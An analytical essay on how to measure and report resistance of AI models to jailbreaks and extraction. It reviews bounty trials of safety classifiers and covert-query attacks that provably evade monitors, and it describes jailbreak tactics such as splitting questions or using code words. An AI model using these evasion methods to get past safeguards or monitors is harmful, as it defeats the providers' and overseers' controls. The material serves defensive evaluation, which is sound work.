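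The researchers also found that the overall risk can be high even when each prompt has only a small chance of working, because those chances add up over many prompts. A developer who checked only whether any prompt worked reliably would miss this risk.

These results are good evidence that failed attempts help predict what happens over larger numbers of similar attempts. They are much weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and the researchers describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive. An adaptive attacker may switch to ciphers after the first few refusals. If the tested prompts were all plain requests, their elicitation probabilities don't measure how well the model resists requests written in cipher, so the attacker could succeed even if the forecast for plain requests was right.

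The longest forecasts in the study also covered only a thousandfold increase in prompts. Alibaba's reported 151 million exchanges with Claude are about 150,000 times as many as in a test of 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues think their method would extend to much larger deployments, but they didn't test this because finding the true answer would have taken too much computation. The fit depends on just ten prompts and the forecasts have no margins of error, so a small error in the slope could produce a very large error in a forecast that far beyond the test.

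### A clean trial, then a failure

Anthropic has published results from several long attack tests on its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen prompts and answers for information about weapons of mass destruction. These are jailbreak tests, so their success rates don't apply to extraction, but they show how well a result of no successful attacks holds up when more people attack.

In the first trial reported in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports submitted contained one.

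The researchers estimated the effort from usage logs and a survey of participants. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The better-known figure of "over 3,000 hours" is near the bottom of that range. By the rule of three, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak imply a rate of at most about one per 1,600 hours, and 3,242 hours imply at most about one per 1,100.

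The trial recorded no failures partly because Anthropic counted only a universal jailbreak as a failure. This disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, since a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Counting those as failures would give about one failure per 520 hours. Sharma and colleagues used the stricter standard because a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable help with nearly every step. This reason doesn't apply well to extraction, because someone training a surrogate can use whatever reasoning traces they get.

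One report did appear to pass all ten questions. The researchers traced this success to a deployment error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but it should count as a failure when judging the whole service, because a real attacker would also have benefited from the error.

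The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system newer than the prototype, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons.

| | Prototype trial | Public demo |
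|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Participants | About 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten | Eight |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | Automatic grading |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

The demo doesn't prove that the prototype would have been broken too. A filter that blocks fewer ordinary requests may also be easier to get past, and automatic grading helped participants improve their attacks. Anthropic adds that it left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the flaws they found.

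Even if the two systems had been identical, the failure would not have contradicted the earlier result. At the highest hazard compatible with 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak, another 3,700 hours would produce at least one about 90% of the time. Laplace's formula puts the chance at 44%. The earlier result therefore gave very little support for the conclusion that the next few thousand hours would probably pass without one too.

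The timing of the successes suggests that the hazard rose. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 1.2 passes for the next two days, assuming the same effort each day. With a constant hazard and independent attackers, the chance that all four passes would fall in the last two days is under 1%. Participants had to clear the questions one after another, which made early passes unlikely, and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort. Real attacks also commonly take time to build and attract more interest when there is something to gain.

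### Later versions

Attackers learned to split forbidden questions into pieces hidden across a long document, or to have the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes systems designed to stop this. An exchange classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. A two-stage version saves compute by sending only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the final version uses signals from inside the model for the first check.

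The researchers attacked each system in a bounty programme. They also attacked a reconstruction of the older design, which differed from the system in the public demo. A flaw was high-risk if attackers could use it to get answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and universal if they could use it to get answers to all eight.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk flaws | Of which universal | High-risk flaws per 100,000 queries |
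|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The final version has the lowest rate, but it also received the fewest queries. If it were no better than the older design, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time. They would have produced 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The attack results therefore suggest an improvement but do not establish it. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the earlier and later tests, which makes the rates harder to compare. There is other evidence of an improvement, because a similar combination of internal signals and a separate classifier did best on a stored collection of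 about 7,000 attack exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues also report how long successful attackers spent on their methods. The four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours, by the attackers' own reports, and the one for the exchange classifier took 100. The single high-risk flaw in the final version took 30 hours. An estimate of how long the final version lasts should also include the time spent by testers who tried and failed, which is censored data. All the testers together spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, so one high-risk flaw per 1,736 hours is a better estimate than one per 30, though it has a wide margin of error.

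The 100-hour attack also shows why each tester's working time matters. In the prototype trial, 183 people worked a total of 4,720 hours, an average of about 26 hours each. Some surely spent much longer, but most probably stopped well before they could have developed an attack that takes 100 hours.

Who does the testing can matter even more. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries, and the rule of three would put the success rate at no more than about one in 190,000. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme nevertheless found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The limit applied to attempts like those of the bounty participants, and the experts' attempts were different.

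## Can resistance be proved without a limit on the attacker's time?

A limit found by testing applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. A mathematical proof could also cover attackers unlike the testers, however long they continue, if its assumptions hold for the real service. Many of the proven results about extraction show that it is easy, and the proofs of resistance cover only particular things, such as a single training record.

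### Models that are provably easy to extract

Logistic regression is a simple model that a bank might use to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. It multiplies each of $d$ inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_0+a_1x_1+\dots+a_dx_d)}}$$

Anyone who sees the exact probability can undo the conversion:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=a_0+a_1x_1+\dots+a_dx_d$$

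Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown numbers, and $d+1$ well-chosen queries determine all of them. With ten inputs, the attacker needs 11 queries to recover the whole model. Setting every input to zero gives $a_0$. If the probability is 20%, for example, $a_0$ is $\ln 0.25$, or about −1.39. Setting the first input to 1 and the rest to zero gives $a_0+a_1$, and therefore $a_1$. Repeating this for each of the other nine inputs gives the remaining numbers.

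Tramèr and colleagues published this attack in 2016, when several prediction services returned such probabilities. A provider can stop it by returning only a yes or a no, but other attacks still work. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues copied linear classifiers from their yes-or-no answers alone. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret threshold between $0 and $100,000. An attacker who always asks about the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, and knows the threshold to within $100 after ten queries. Classifiers with more inputs require more queries, but the number still grows slowly with the accuracy wanted. For a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs, 900 queries gave a nearly exact copy of the decision boundary. The queries would have cost nine cents at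 Amazon's price at the time. The answers don't reveal how confident the model is, so the copy matches its decisions but not its probabilities.

The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues also solved for unknown numbers, and it recovered the width and final layer of two OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces, so the 2024 prices no longer show the cost of attacking their current models.

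The algebra remains valid for any service that still returns log-probabilities and lets callers bias them. A caller who sees only text can also estimate a probability by sending a prompt repeatedly and counting how often each word comes next, but this is slow. Measuring a 50% chance with a typical error of a tenth of a percentage point takes about 250,000 repetitions, and most words in the vocabulary would be too unlikely to appear.

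### Extraction as a learning problem

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that an attacker who chooses queries to a deployed model is doing the same thing. They define an extraction attack by the number of queries it uses, the largest error allowed in the surrogate, and the probability of staying within that error. A learning algorithm that can query any input and meets these requirements is also an extraction attack. A better learning algorithm published for an unrelated purpose can therefore weaken a model's protection.

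In principle, the same connection could produce proofs of resistance, because some kinds of model provably take many examples to learn. But the known lower limits on the number of examples are of little use to a provider, because they concern the hardest cases within a class of models, and a particular deployed model may be much easier to learn. Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that for deep neural networks, even the effect of one query on the range of possible models is very hard to analyse. Zhao and colleagues consider current theory insufficient to quantify the fundamental limits of extraction.

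### Adding wrong answers

A provider can try to confuse an attacker by flipping each yes-or-no answer independently with probability $\rho$. The attacker can counter this by sending the same input repeatedly and taking the majority answer. If $\rho = 0.2$, the majority is right 94% of the time with five repetitions and 99% of the time with eleven.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this method works for any $\rho$ below one half. If an attack needs $q$ queries without noise and fails with probability $\delta$, majority voting multiplies the number of queries by

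$$\frac{8}{(1-2\rho)^2}\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

and at most doubles the chance of failure. Better learning algorithms for linear classifiers avoid the logarithm, and their costs grow roughly in proportion to $1/(1-2\rho)^2$. The square appears because flipping answers shrinks the average signal by a factor of $1-2\rho$, and averaging out noise takes a number of samples that grows with the inverse square of the signal. The last column below assumes that the attacker can't send queries any faster.

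| Wrong answers | Queries multiplied by about | A three-month campaign becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 5 months |
| 20% | 2.8 | 8 months |
| 30% | 6.3 | 19 months |
| 40% | 25 | 6 years |
| 45% | 100 | 25 years |

A delay of five months may be useful if the provider expects to replace the model within the year. But few customers would pay for a model that gets one answer in five wrong, and an attacker with three times as many accounts could cancel out the delay. In the experiment with 64 inputs, an error rate of 40% raised the cost of the copy from $0.09 to $3.65.

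The provider can defeat majority voting by making its errors permanent, for instance by using a secret key and the input to decide whether to flip the answer. Repeating a query then returns the same wrong answer. But the attacker can ask about many slightly different inputs. Most of them have the same true answer and their errors are still independent, so a learner that never repeats a query is unaffected. Permanent errors give lasting protection only where the answers to similar inputs reveal little about each other, or where the attacker wants the answer to one particular question, in which case honest customers who ask that question never get the right answer either.

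A provider can also concentrate its errors near the model's decision boundary, where efficient attackers send most of their queries. In a design by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, the service draws a slightly different linear model for each query, so its answers are consistent in clear cases but almost random near the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the efficient attacks they tried failed against this design, but a cruder method worked. They sent random inputs, multiplied each one by +1 or −1 according to the answer, and averaged the results, which gave roughly the direction of the original model. A rough copy took up to 10,000 queries, or $1, and one a hundred times more accurate took about 10 million, or $1,000. The defence made a precise copy far more expensive but not impossible, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues still consider this kind of noise the most promising to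 develop.

### Why query monitoring has no general proof

A provider that doesn't want to give wrong answers can monitor queries and cut off anyone who seems to be extracting the model. Karchmer (2022) asked whether such monitoring could be provably secure. He calls a monitor complete if it lets honest customers use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers from reconstructing it. A monitor with both properties would give provable security for any model that is hard to learn from ordinary queries, because it would restrict attackers to queries that look ordinary.

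He then showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient monitor can have both properties for an important class of models. The proof uses a kind of attack that Canetti and Karchmer (2021) designed for a different purpose in *Covert Learning*. They imagined a biologist who runs experiments in public and wants to learn from the results without letting onlookers learn the same thing.

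Their simplest example is a parity function. The input is a string of bits, and a secret subset of the positions determines the output, which is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. An attacker can find the subset by sending strings with a single one in them, but a monitor would easily notice such strings. The covert attacker first gets the answers to $n$ random strings $a_1,\dots,a_n$. To hide a revealing query $q$, the attacker secretly selects some of these strings ($s_i=1$ for the ones selected and 0 for the rest), adds them to $q$ bit by bit, and flips a few bits at random. With $e$ for the flipped bits, the masked query is

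$$q' = q+\sum_i s_i a_i+e \pmod 2$$

Parity functions preserve addition, so the answer is

$$f(q')=f(q)+\sum_i s_i f(a_i)+f(e) \pmod 2$$

The attacker knows every $f(a_i)$ and which strings went into the mask, so it can subtract those strings' values to recover $f(q)$. The flipped bits occasionally cause an error, which the attacker can remove by repeating the query with fresh masks. The monitor sees only a string that looks random. To distinguish it from a random string, the monitor would have to solve learning parity with noise, a problem with no known efficient method. Canetti and Karchmer extend the idea to decision trees, where the attacker can't decode single answers but can combine many of them to find the patterns that matter.

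Karchmer's theorem covers models that a decision tree of manageable size could compute. Unless learning parity with noise is much easier than cryptographers believe, any efficient monitor that meets a basic standard of completeness for such a model must let some attackers through. These attackers don't need to know how the monitor works or adjust to its responses. Observing them for longer doesn't help the monitor, as long as computation stays within realistic limits.

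The theorem assumes, roughly, that honest customers send random bit strings, but customers of a language model send sentences. A masked query would look like gibberish to a chatbot provider, and a simple filter would catch it. To use the attack on a language model, someone would have to disguise each query as a natural request and still decode the answer, and the proof doesn't show how. The theorem also doesn't predict how often a given detector will succeed against ordinary attackers, which has to be measured, as in the October benchmark.

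The theorem doesn't cover several practical defences, because they don't depend on telling attackers' queries from customers'. A provider can check identities, trace payment details, limit the total number of queries, or return less information to everyone. The theorem also doesn't apply to monitors that block many honest customers, though few companies could afford to lose that much business.

Altering the answers may also help, but Canetti and Karchmer show that the attacker can sometimes notice. The attacker mixes in test queries with known answers, which the provider can't distinguish from the other queries. If the provider alters too many answers, the attacker detects it and stops, which avoids training on bad data but leaves the attacker without a copy.

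### Guarantees that hold for any number of queries

Differential privacy is the best-known guarantee of this kind. As Canetti and Karchmer explain, it protects the sensitive data used in training by limiting how far the result can depend on any single example. A training procedure $A$ satisfies it if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

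$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure. The same limit applies to anything computed from the trained model, including the answers to a million queries. For example, suppose a model that had never seen a certain phone number would have a one in two million chance of producing it by luck in half a million attempts. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, training on the number can multiply that chance by at most about 3,000, which raises it to about 0.15%, plus $\delta$. More attempts raise the chance of a lucky guess, but they don't raise the maximum multiplier.

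The protection weakens if the number appears in several records, because the limit then becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$ for $k$ of them, with a larger allowance for failure. It also weakens with every query if the developer trains the model normally and adds noise to each answer instead. A thousand answers with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 each can add up to an $\varepsilon$ of 10, so these systems do need a limit on queries.

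Differential privacy does not protect the model's function. The developer could publish all the weights of a model trained with differential privacy, giving competitors the whole model, without weakening the guarantee to the people in the training data.

Withholding information also protects it however long an attack lasts. If a service's replies would be the same whatever a secret was, no number of queries can reveal the secret. A system prompt that contains no password can't leak one, and a model can't recite a document that neither it nor the systems connected to it have ever contained. For protected reasoning, a provider could keep the text on its own servers instead of giving customers an encrypted copy, so that attackers couldn't get a weaker model to read the copy out.

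But it wouldn't hide the reasoning completely, because the visible answer depends on that reasoning. Allouah and colleagues trained student models on the reasoning summaries of commercial frontier models and found that even ordinary training passed on some real capability. The guarantee covers only replies that don't depend on the secret, and it is easier to keep replies independent of a password than of the way a model reasons.

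### Limits on total output

A provider can limit how much any attacker learns by capping the model's total output. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, each token carries at most 15 bits of information, so a lifetime cap of one million tokens keeps the total below two megabytes. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, fill 16 gigabytes. Nobody can reconstruct an arbitrary file of that size from two megabytes of output, whatever the queries.

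The guarantee is weak for smaller targets. A system prompt may be 500 tokens long, and an attacker who already has a good model may need only a few thousand worked solutions to improve one skill. The cap also has to apply to the attacker as a whole. If it applied to each account, someone with 20,000 accounts, as in the proxy network that Anthropic described, could collect up to 37 gigabytes. A daily limit doesn't solve this, since the total grows for as long as the attacker continues.

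*OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control, includes a theorem about how high a cap can be. To prevent copies with an error of $r$ or less, the number of answers $N$ must satisfy

$$N < c\,\frac{m+\ln(1/\delta)}{r^2}$$

where $m$ measures the complexity of the model, $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is a small probability of failure. To rule out copies with a 10% error, the provider needs a cap about a hundred times lower than it would need to rule out only those with a 1% error. The formula gives the highest cap that could possibly work, so staying below it doesn't prove that a model is safe. An attacker who starts with a good surrogate may need far fewer answers. For attackers with unlimited queries and computing power, the proposal proves that no scheme of its kind is perfectly secure.

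A provider could also make queries require more computation from the caller instead of forbidding them. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) applies an idea familiar from cryptocurrencies, requiring a caller's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives the model's answer. The puzzles are calibrated so that callers whose queries seem to reveal more about the model get harder ones.

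How well this holds up against a patient attacker depends on how quickly the puzzles get harder. Suppose each query takes one second of computing at first, and the time doubles after every 1,000 suspicious queries from an account. Each query in the twentieth thousand then takes about six days, which is too slow for the attacker to continue on that account. But if the attacker spreads the same 20,000 queries evenly over 20 accounts, they take about five and a half hours of computing in total. Queries that look like a normal customer's would also get easy puzzles, so the scheme has the same weaknesses as the detector that sets the difficulty.

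### Can every useful model be imitated?

Some people argue that defences against copying must eventually fail because the good answers customers pay for are also good training data, so a model can't be useful without being easy to copy.

This is false as a general rule. A digital signature service is useful because customers can send it any document and get back a signature that others can check. Cryptographers have good reason to believe that an attacker could collect millions of these signatures without learning to forge a new one, because the signatures don't reveal the service's secret key in any usable way. A language model, by contrast, is useful because its answers follow patterns that carry over from one question to the next, and a surrogate can learn those patterns too.

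An attacker with unlimited queries may still fail to copy a model. In theory the attacker could record the answer to every possible prompt, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ prompts of just 20 tokens. In practice an attacker has to learn from a small sample, and the quality of the copy depends on the sample, the surrogate model and the training method.

In the contest that Allouah and colleagues describe, the provider has to stay close to its original model and the copier can only reweight the answers it receives. With $v(x,y)$ again for the training value of an answer, the game is

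$$\min_{\text{released answers}}\;\max_{\text{copier's weighting}}\;\mathbb{E}[v(x,y)]$$

Both sides of the game provably have a best strategy. The game is defined without reference to hours or queries, but it measures the value of an average answer, so a copier can still gain by collecting more answers.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how much a provider can reduce the training value of its answers while changing them only slightly. If training value is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the defence can lower the average value of an answer by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, where $\kappa$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the released model's answers depart from the original's. With $\kappa=0.02$, an average value of 0.5 can fall no lower than 0.4. To remove most of the value, the provider has to change its answers a good deal, and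 customers will probably notice.

The researchers also built a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities for the next token with those of a small stand-in for the student:

$$\pi_{\text{released}}\propto \pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\gamma}\;\pi_{\text{student}}^{\,\gamma}$$

Tokens become rarer when only the teacher considers them likely, and a student would probably learn most from those tokens. A larger $\gamma$ strengthens the defence. The defence was compared with antidistillation sampling (ADS) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set, using a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. The adaptive student gave more weight to the most useful answers.

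| Problems | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| MATH | ADS | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% |

The defences lowered the adaptive student's GSM8K score by 5 to 7 points and the teacher's by about as much. That is a poor trade-off for a provider whose customers want correct answers. The real trade-off is probably worse, because the adaptive student never chose its own prompts or sent extra queries, and the researchers regard its scores as a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

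Even without a defence, however, the student finished 30 points behind its teacher on GSM8K and 47 points behind on MATH. In Jiang's experiments, where the surrogate was larger and trained on 10,000 answers, the gap in mathematics was about 11 points. So people can imitate a useful language model, but with widely varying success. A copy that is 47 points behind may leave a competitor with nothing worth selling, while one that is 11 points behind could be good enough for a cheap product.

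The cost varies as widely. Suppose a provider charges $15 per million tokens and an average answer has 2,000 tokens. Ten thousand answers would cost $300, while the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would cost about $4.5 million. Neither figure includes the cost of training the surrogate, or of building its starting model if the attacker has no good open model to use. Trying to copy a narrow skill is therefore cheap, and a provider can protect it better by limiting who gets access than by making each answer slightly less useful.

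## How should a robustness claim be stated and kept up to date?

No one has proved that a language model's function is safe from extraction by an attacker with unlimited time, so a developer who calls a model robust has to state how much effort it withstood. Makers of safes and smartcards have the same problem, and their certificates state how much effort the product resists but don't cover attackers who use more.

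### Safe ratings

The American safety organisation UL rates burglary-resistant safes under a standard called UL 687. In the ratings TL-15 and TL-30, "TL" stands for tool and the number is the minutes of net working time the safe must withstand. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, explains that the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. Real burglars stop and change tools, so a break-in takes much longer than the rated time.

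The testers win if they open the safe's door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*. Two people attack the safe, and the rules limit their tools. For RSC II, a rating below TL-15, American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* lists hammers of up to eight pounds, pry bars of up to five feet and drills of up to half an inch. UL (2009) also lists classes for safes that resist cutting torches and explosives. In some classes the testers attack the whole safe body, but for an ordinary TL-15 or TL-30 rating they attack only the door and front, so the rating does not cover the back.

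A buyer can therefore learn from a short code what the testers attacked, with what kind of tools and for how long. Buyers don't take "TL-30" to mean that the safe can't be opened. Security Safe Store describes TL-15 as offering only "a limited degree of protection".

### The Common Criteria score

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Its evaluators score each attack by the effort it takes, which they call attack potential. Under the scheme's evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), an attack earns points for five things:

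- elapsed time, from 0 to 19 points
- the attacker's expertise, from 0 for a layman to 8 for experts in several fields
- knowledge of the target, from 0 for public information to 11 for closely guarded secrets
- window of opportunity, meaning how much access the attack needs, from 0 to 10
- equipment, from 0 for standard tools to 9 for several kinds of custom-built ones

The points for time rise unevenly:

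| Time to find and carry out the attack | Points |
|---|---|
| Up to one day | 0 |
| Up to one week | 1 |
| Up to two weeks | 2 |
| Up to one month | 4 |
| Up to two months | 7 |
| Up to three months | 10 |
| Up to four months | 13 |
| Up to five months | 15 |
| Up to six months | 17 |
| More than six months | 19 |

A total of 10 to 13 is "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 is "moderate", 20 to 24 is "high", and 25 or more is "beyond high". A product fails certification at every level if an attack scoring 9 or less breaks it.

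The manual gives the example of an attack on a system whose users choose a PIN of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets every five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes without being locked out, and will find the PIN after 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. The attack gets 1 point for taking less than a week. It gets none for anything else, because a layman can do it with no inside knowledge or special equipment at terminals that nobody guards. Under Common Criteria, a score of 1 is too low to rate.

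Once the evaluators have shown that an attack works, they can often estimate how long the rest would take, so they don't need to type in 2,513 PINs to reach this score. Extraction testers can do the same. If a method recovers one reasoning trace in every 50 queries, collecting 10,000 traces will take about 500,000 queries. Testers can estimate this from a short test without sending all the queries, but only for attacks they have already found.

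The scoring also limits how much credit a product gets for making attacks take longer. An unskilled attacker with public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment scores 19 after seven months and still 19 after seven years. A product certified at either of the top two levels must resist attacks with that score, so its certification implies that it resists such an attacker indefinitely. According to the manual, its point values are "not mathematically proven".

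Smartcard evaluators using the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card, then add the two scores. Separate scores would also suit protected reasoning, where an attacker may need weeks to find a method but only an afternoon to reuse it.

### Attackers who can't be caught in the act

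A burglar has to stand next to the safe, so each extra minute increases the chance that somebody comes, but a remote attacker can work from home for months. In an example from Common Criteria, regular patrols of a building prevent an intruder from getting two undisturbed weeks with a machine, but this protection doesn't apply if the machine accepts remote connections. A burglar who flees halfway through drilling leaves with nothing, while an attacker whose account is closed by an AI provider keeps every answer collected so far and can open another account.

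An attacker with a working method for extracting reasoning doesn't have to start again each time, as a safe-cracker does with each new safe. In a presentation on scoring attacks, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and notes that connected devices make remote attacks much more important than physical ones.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of how difficult an extraction campaign is, because an attacker can shorten the campaign by using more accounts. Suppose an expert with extensive attack scripts collects a million answers over three months, using only public information. The campaign gets 10 points for time, 6 for expertise, 4 for equipment and 10 for needing more than a month of access, for a total of 30, which is rated "beyond high". If the expert uses more accounts and collects the same number of answers in a week, time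 falls to 1 point and access to 4, and the total falls to 15, which is rated only "moderate". Under the manual, evaluators should use the lower-scoring combination when one factor can replace another, so 15 is the fairer score. That score is still uncertain, because an attack that needs a hundred or more copies of a product also gets 10 points for access, and the rules don't cover whether a hundred accounts count as a hundred copies.

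Under the manual, an attack counts as impossible if stealing a key takes two weeks and the company changes the key every week. A business could protect a password-like code in a system prompt the same way. Regular changes wouldn't help against copying a model's function, because a copied coding skill remains useful long after the provider has replaced the model.

### Expert time to a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already measures AI safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Of the two systems AISI compared in its trends report, one took 10 minutes and the other took over seven hours. More recently, AISI researchers needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber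 attack tests*. OpenAI has since updated those safeguards several times, so the six-hour result describes an earlier version. A configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

Expert time is easy to understand and measures how long a skilled adversary would have to work, but one figure per model isn't enough because the time can vary widely by topic. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that quoted only the five-hour figure would be describing its model's best-defended topic.

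A single time to success is also a very rough estimate of the average. If the six hours came from one attempt, and the chance of succeeding in the next hour stayed the same throughout, the average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours. To narrow that range, several experts would have to attack the same version separately, and the report would have to include those who gave up.

An equivalent measure for extraction would replace the universal jailbreak with a fixed amount of stolen material. For protected reasoning, that amount could be the number of leaked traces at which a surrogate trained on them starts to beat one trained on what customers see. Testers would then report how long it took to find an extraction method and how long it took to collect that many traces. They would need experts in training models as well as in breaking safeguards, and every team would have to start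 from the same surrogate and the same set of prompts.

Expert time is a much less useful measure of robustness when the attacker copies a model's function from its ordinary answers. The attacker only has to buy answers and train a surrogate on them, without breaking any safeguard, so the number of answers and their price are better measures.

### A claim that others can check

The claim "Our model is resistant to extraction" is vague because it leaves out what the attackers wanted, how hard they tried and which model they attacked. Researchers often leave out the same details. Oliynyk and colleagues found that few papers on stealing image classifiers explicitly defined what the attacker knows and can do, and that some defined one attacker but tested a different one.

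Here is the same claim in a form that an outsider could check. The company, the model and all the numbers are invented.

| Part of the claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Asset | Protected reasoning on programming and cybersecurity problems |
| Success threshold | One team collects 2,000 traces, each at least a full paraphrase. In the developer's own training runs, this was the smallest number that made a surrogate better than one trained on visible answers |
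| Access | The public API with every model and setting on sale, all safeguards on, and a monitoring team that doesn't know about the test |
| Attacker knowledge | A written description of the safeguards, all extraction methods published by 1 February 2027, and a good open model as the surrogate |
| Budget | 12 separate teams, each with 120 hours of expert work over six weeks, 50 accounts, 500,000 queries, and $20,000 for queries and computation |
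| Result | No team reached the threshold. The largest haul was 310 traces. With 95% confidence, fewer than 22% of comparable teams would succeed |
| Version and date | Example-3.1 with safeguard release 14, tested from 1 February to 14 March 2027 |
| Retest | After any change to the model or safeguards, any new feature that handles reasoning, or any relevant published attack, and after six months in any case |

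The surrogate's starting model belongs under attacker knowledge because it can account for much of the surrogate's performance. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that earlier research overlooked the advantage an attacker gets from a pre-trained model.

The upper limit of 22% comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three, applied to teams instead of attempts. It is high because there were only 12 teams. The developer would need 59 unsuccessful teams to bring it down to 5%. The teams' six million queries weren't independent, so counting them as separate attempts would make the limit misleadingly low.

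The detailed claim also lets a reader find its weak point. The best team collected 310 traces with 50 accounts, or 6.2 per account. If the number of traces grows in proportion to the number of accounts, an attacker using the same method would need 323 accounts to collect 2,000 traces. The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported used thousands of accounts. So although the model passed its test, the published result gives good reason to think a large campaign would succeed.

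A candid developer would point this out itself. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs a Common Criteria certification body, requires evaluators to report known weaknesses that an attacker one level stronger than the tested one could exploit. Following that rule for the invented model would mean adding a line about the 323 accounts.

Test budgets would be easier to compare if testers used a common scale. Europe has a standard for fixed-time evaluations of IT products, EN 17640, which defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task, according to iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022). Extraction testers have no such scale, and gaps in published tests make it hard to build one from past results.

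### Why claims go out of date

A test covers one version of a model on certain dates. A robustness claim based on it can become outdated when the model, its features or the known attack methods change. Better open models can also make the claim outdated, because an attacker who starts with one may need only 1,000 stolen traces instead of the 2,000 the testers assumed.

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined extraction attacks on prediction services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++ that classify the emotion in a photographed face or the sentiment of a text. The researchers describe their historical data as covering four years, though its more than 1.7 million queries date from 2020 to 2022. The services' vulnerability changed over that time, and updates to the underlying models affected how well the attacks worked. The researchers also suspected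 that the companies had invested too little in protecting their models.

This is good evidence that an extraction score can change even when the product's name stays the same. The services were simple classifiers, though, so the study can't show how quickly a claim about a language model goes out of date. Language models probably change faster, since providers now release new versions every few months.

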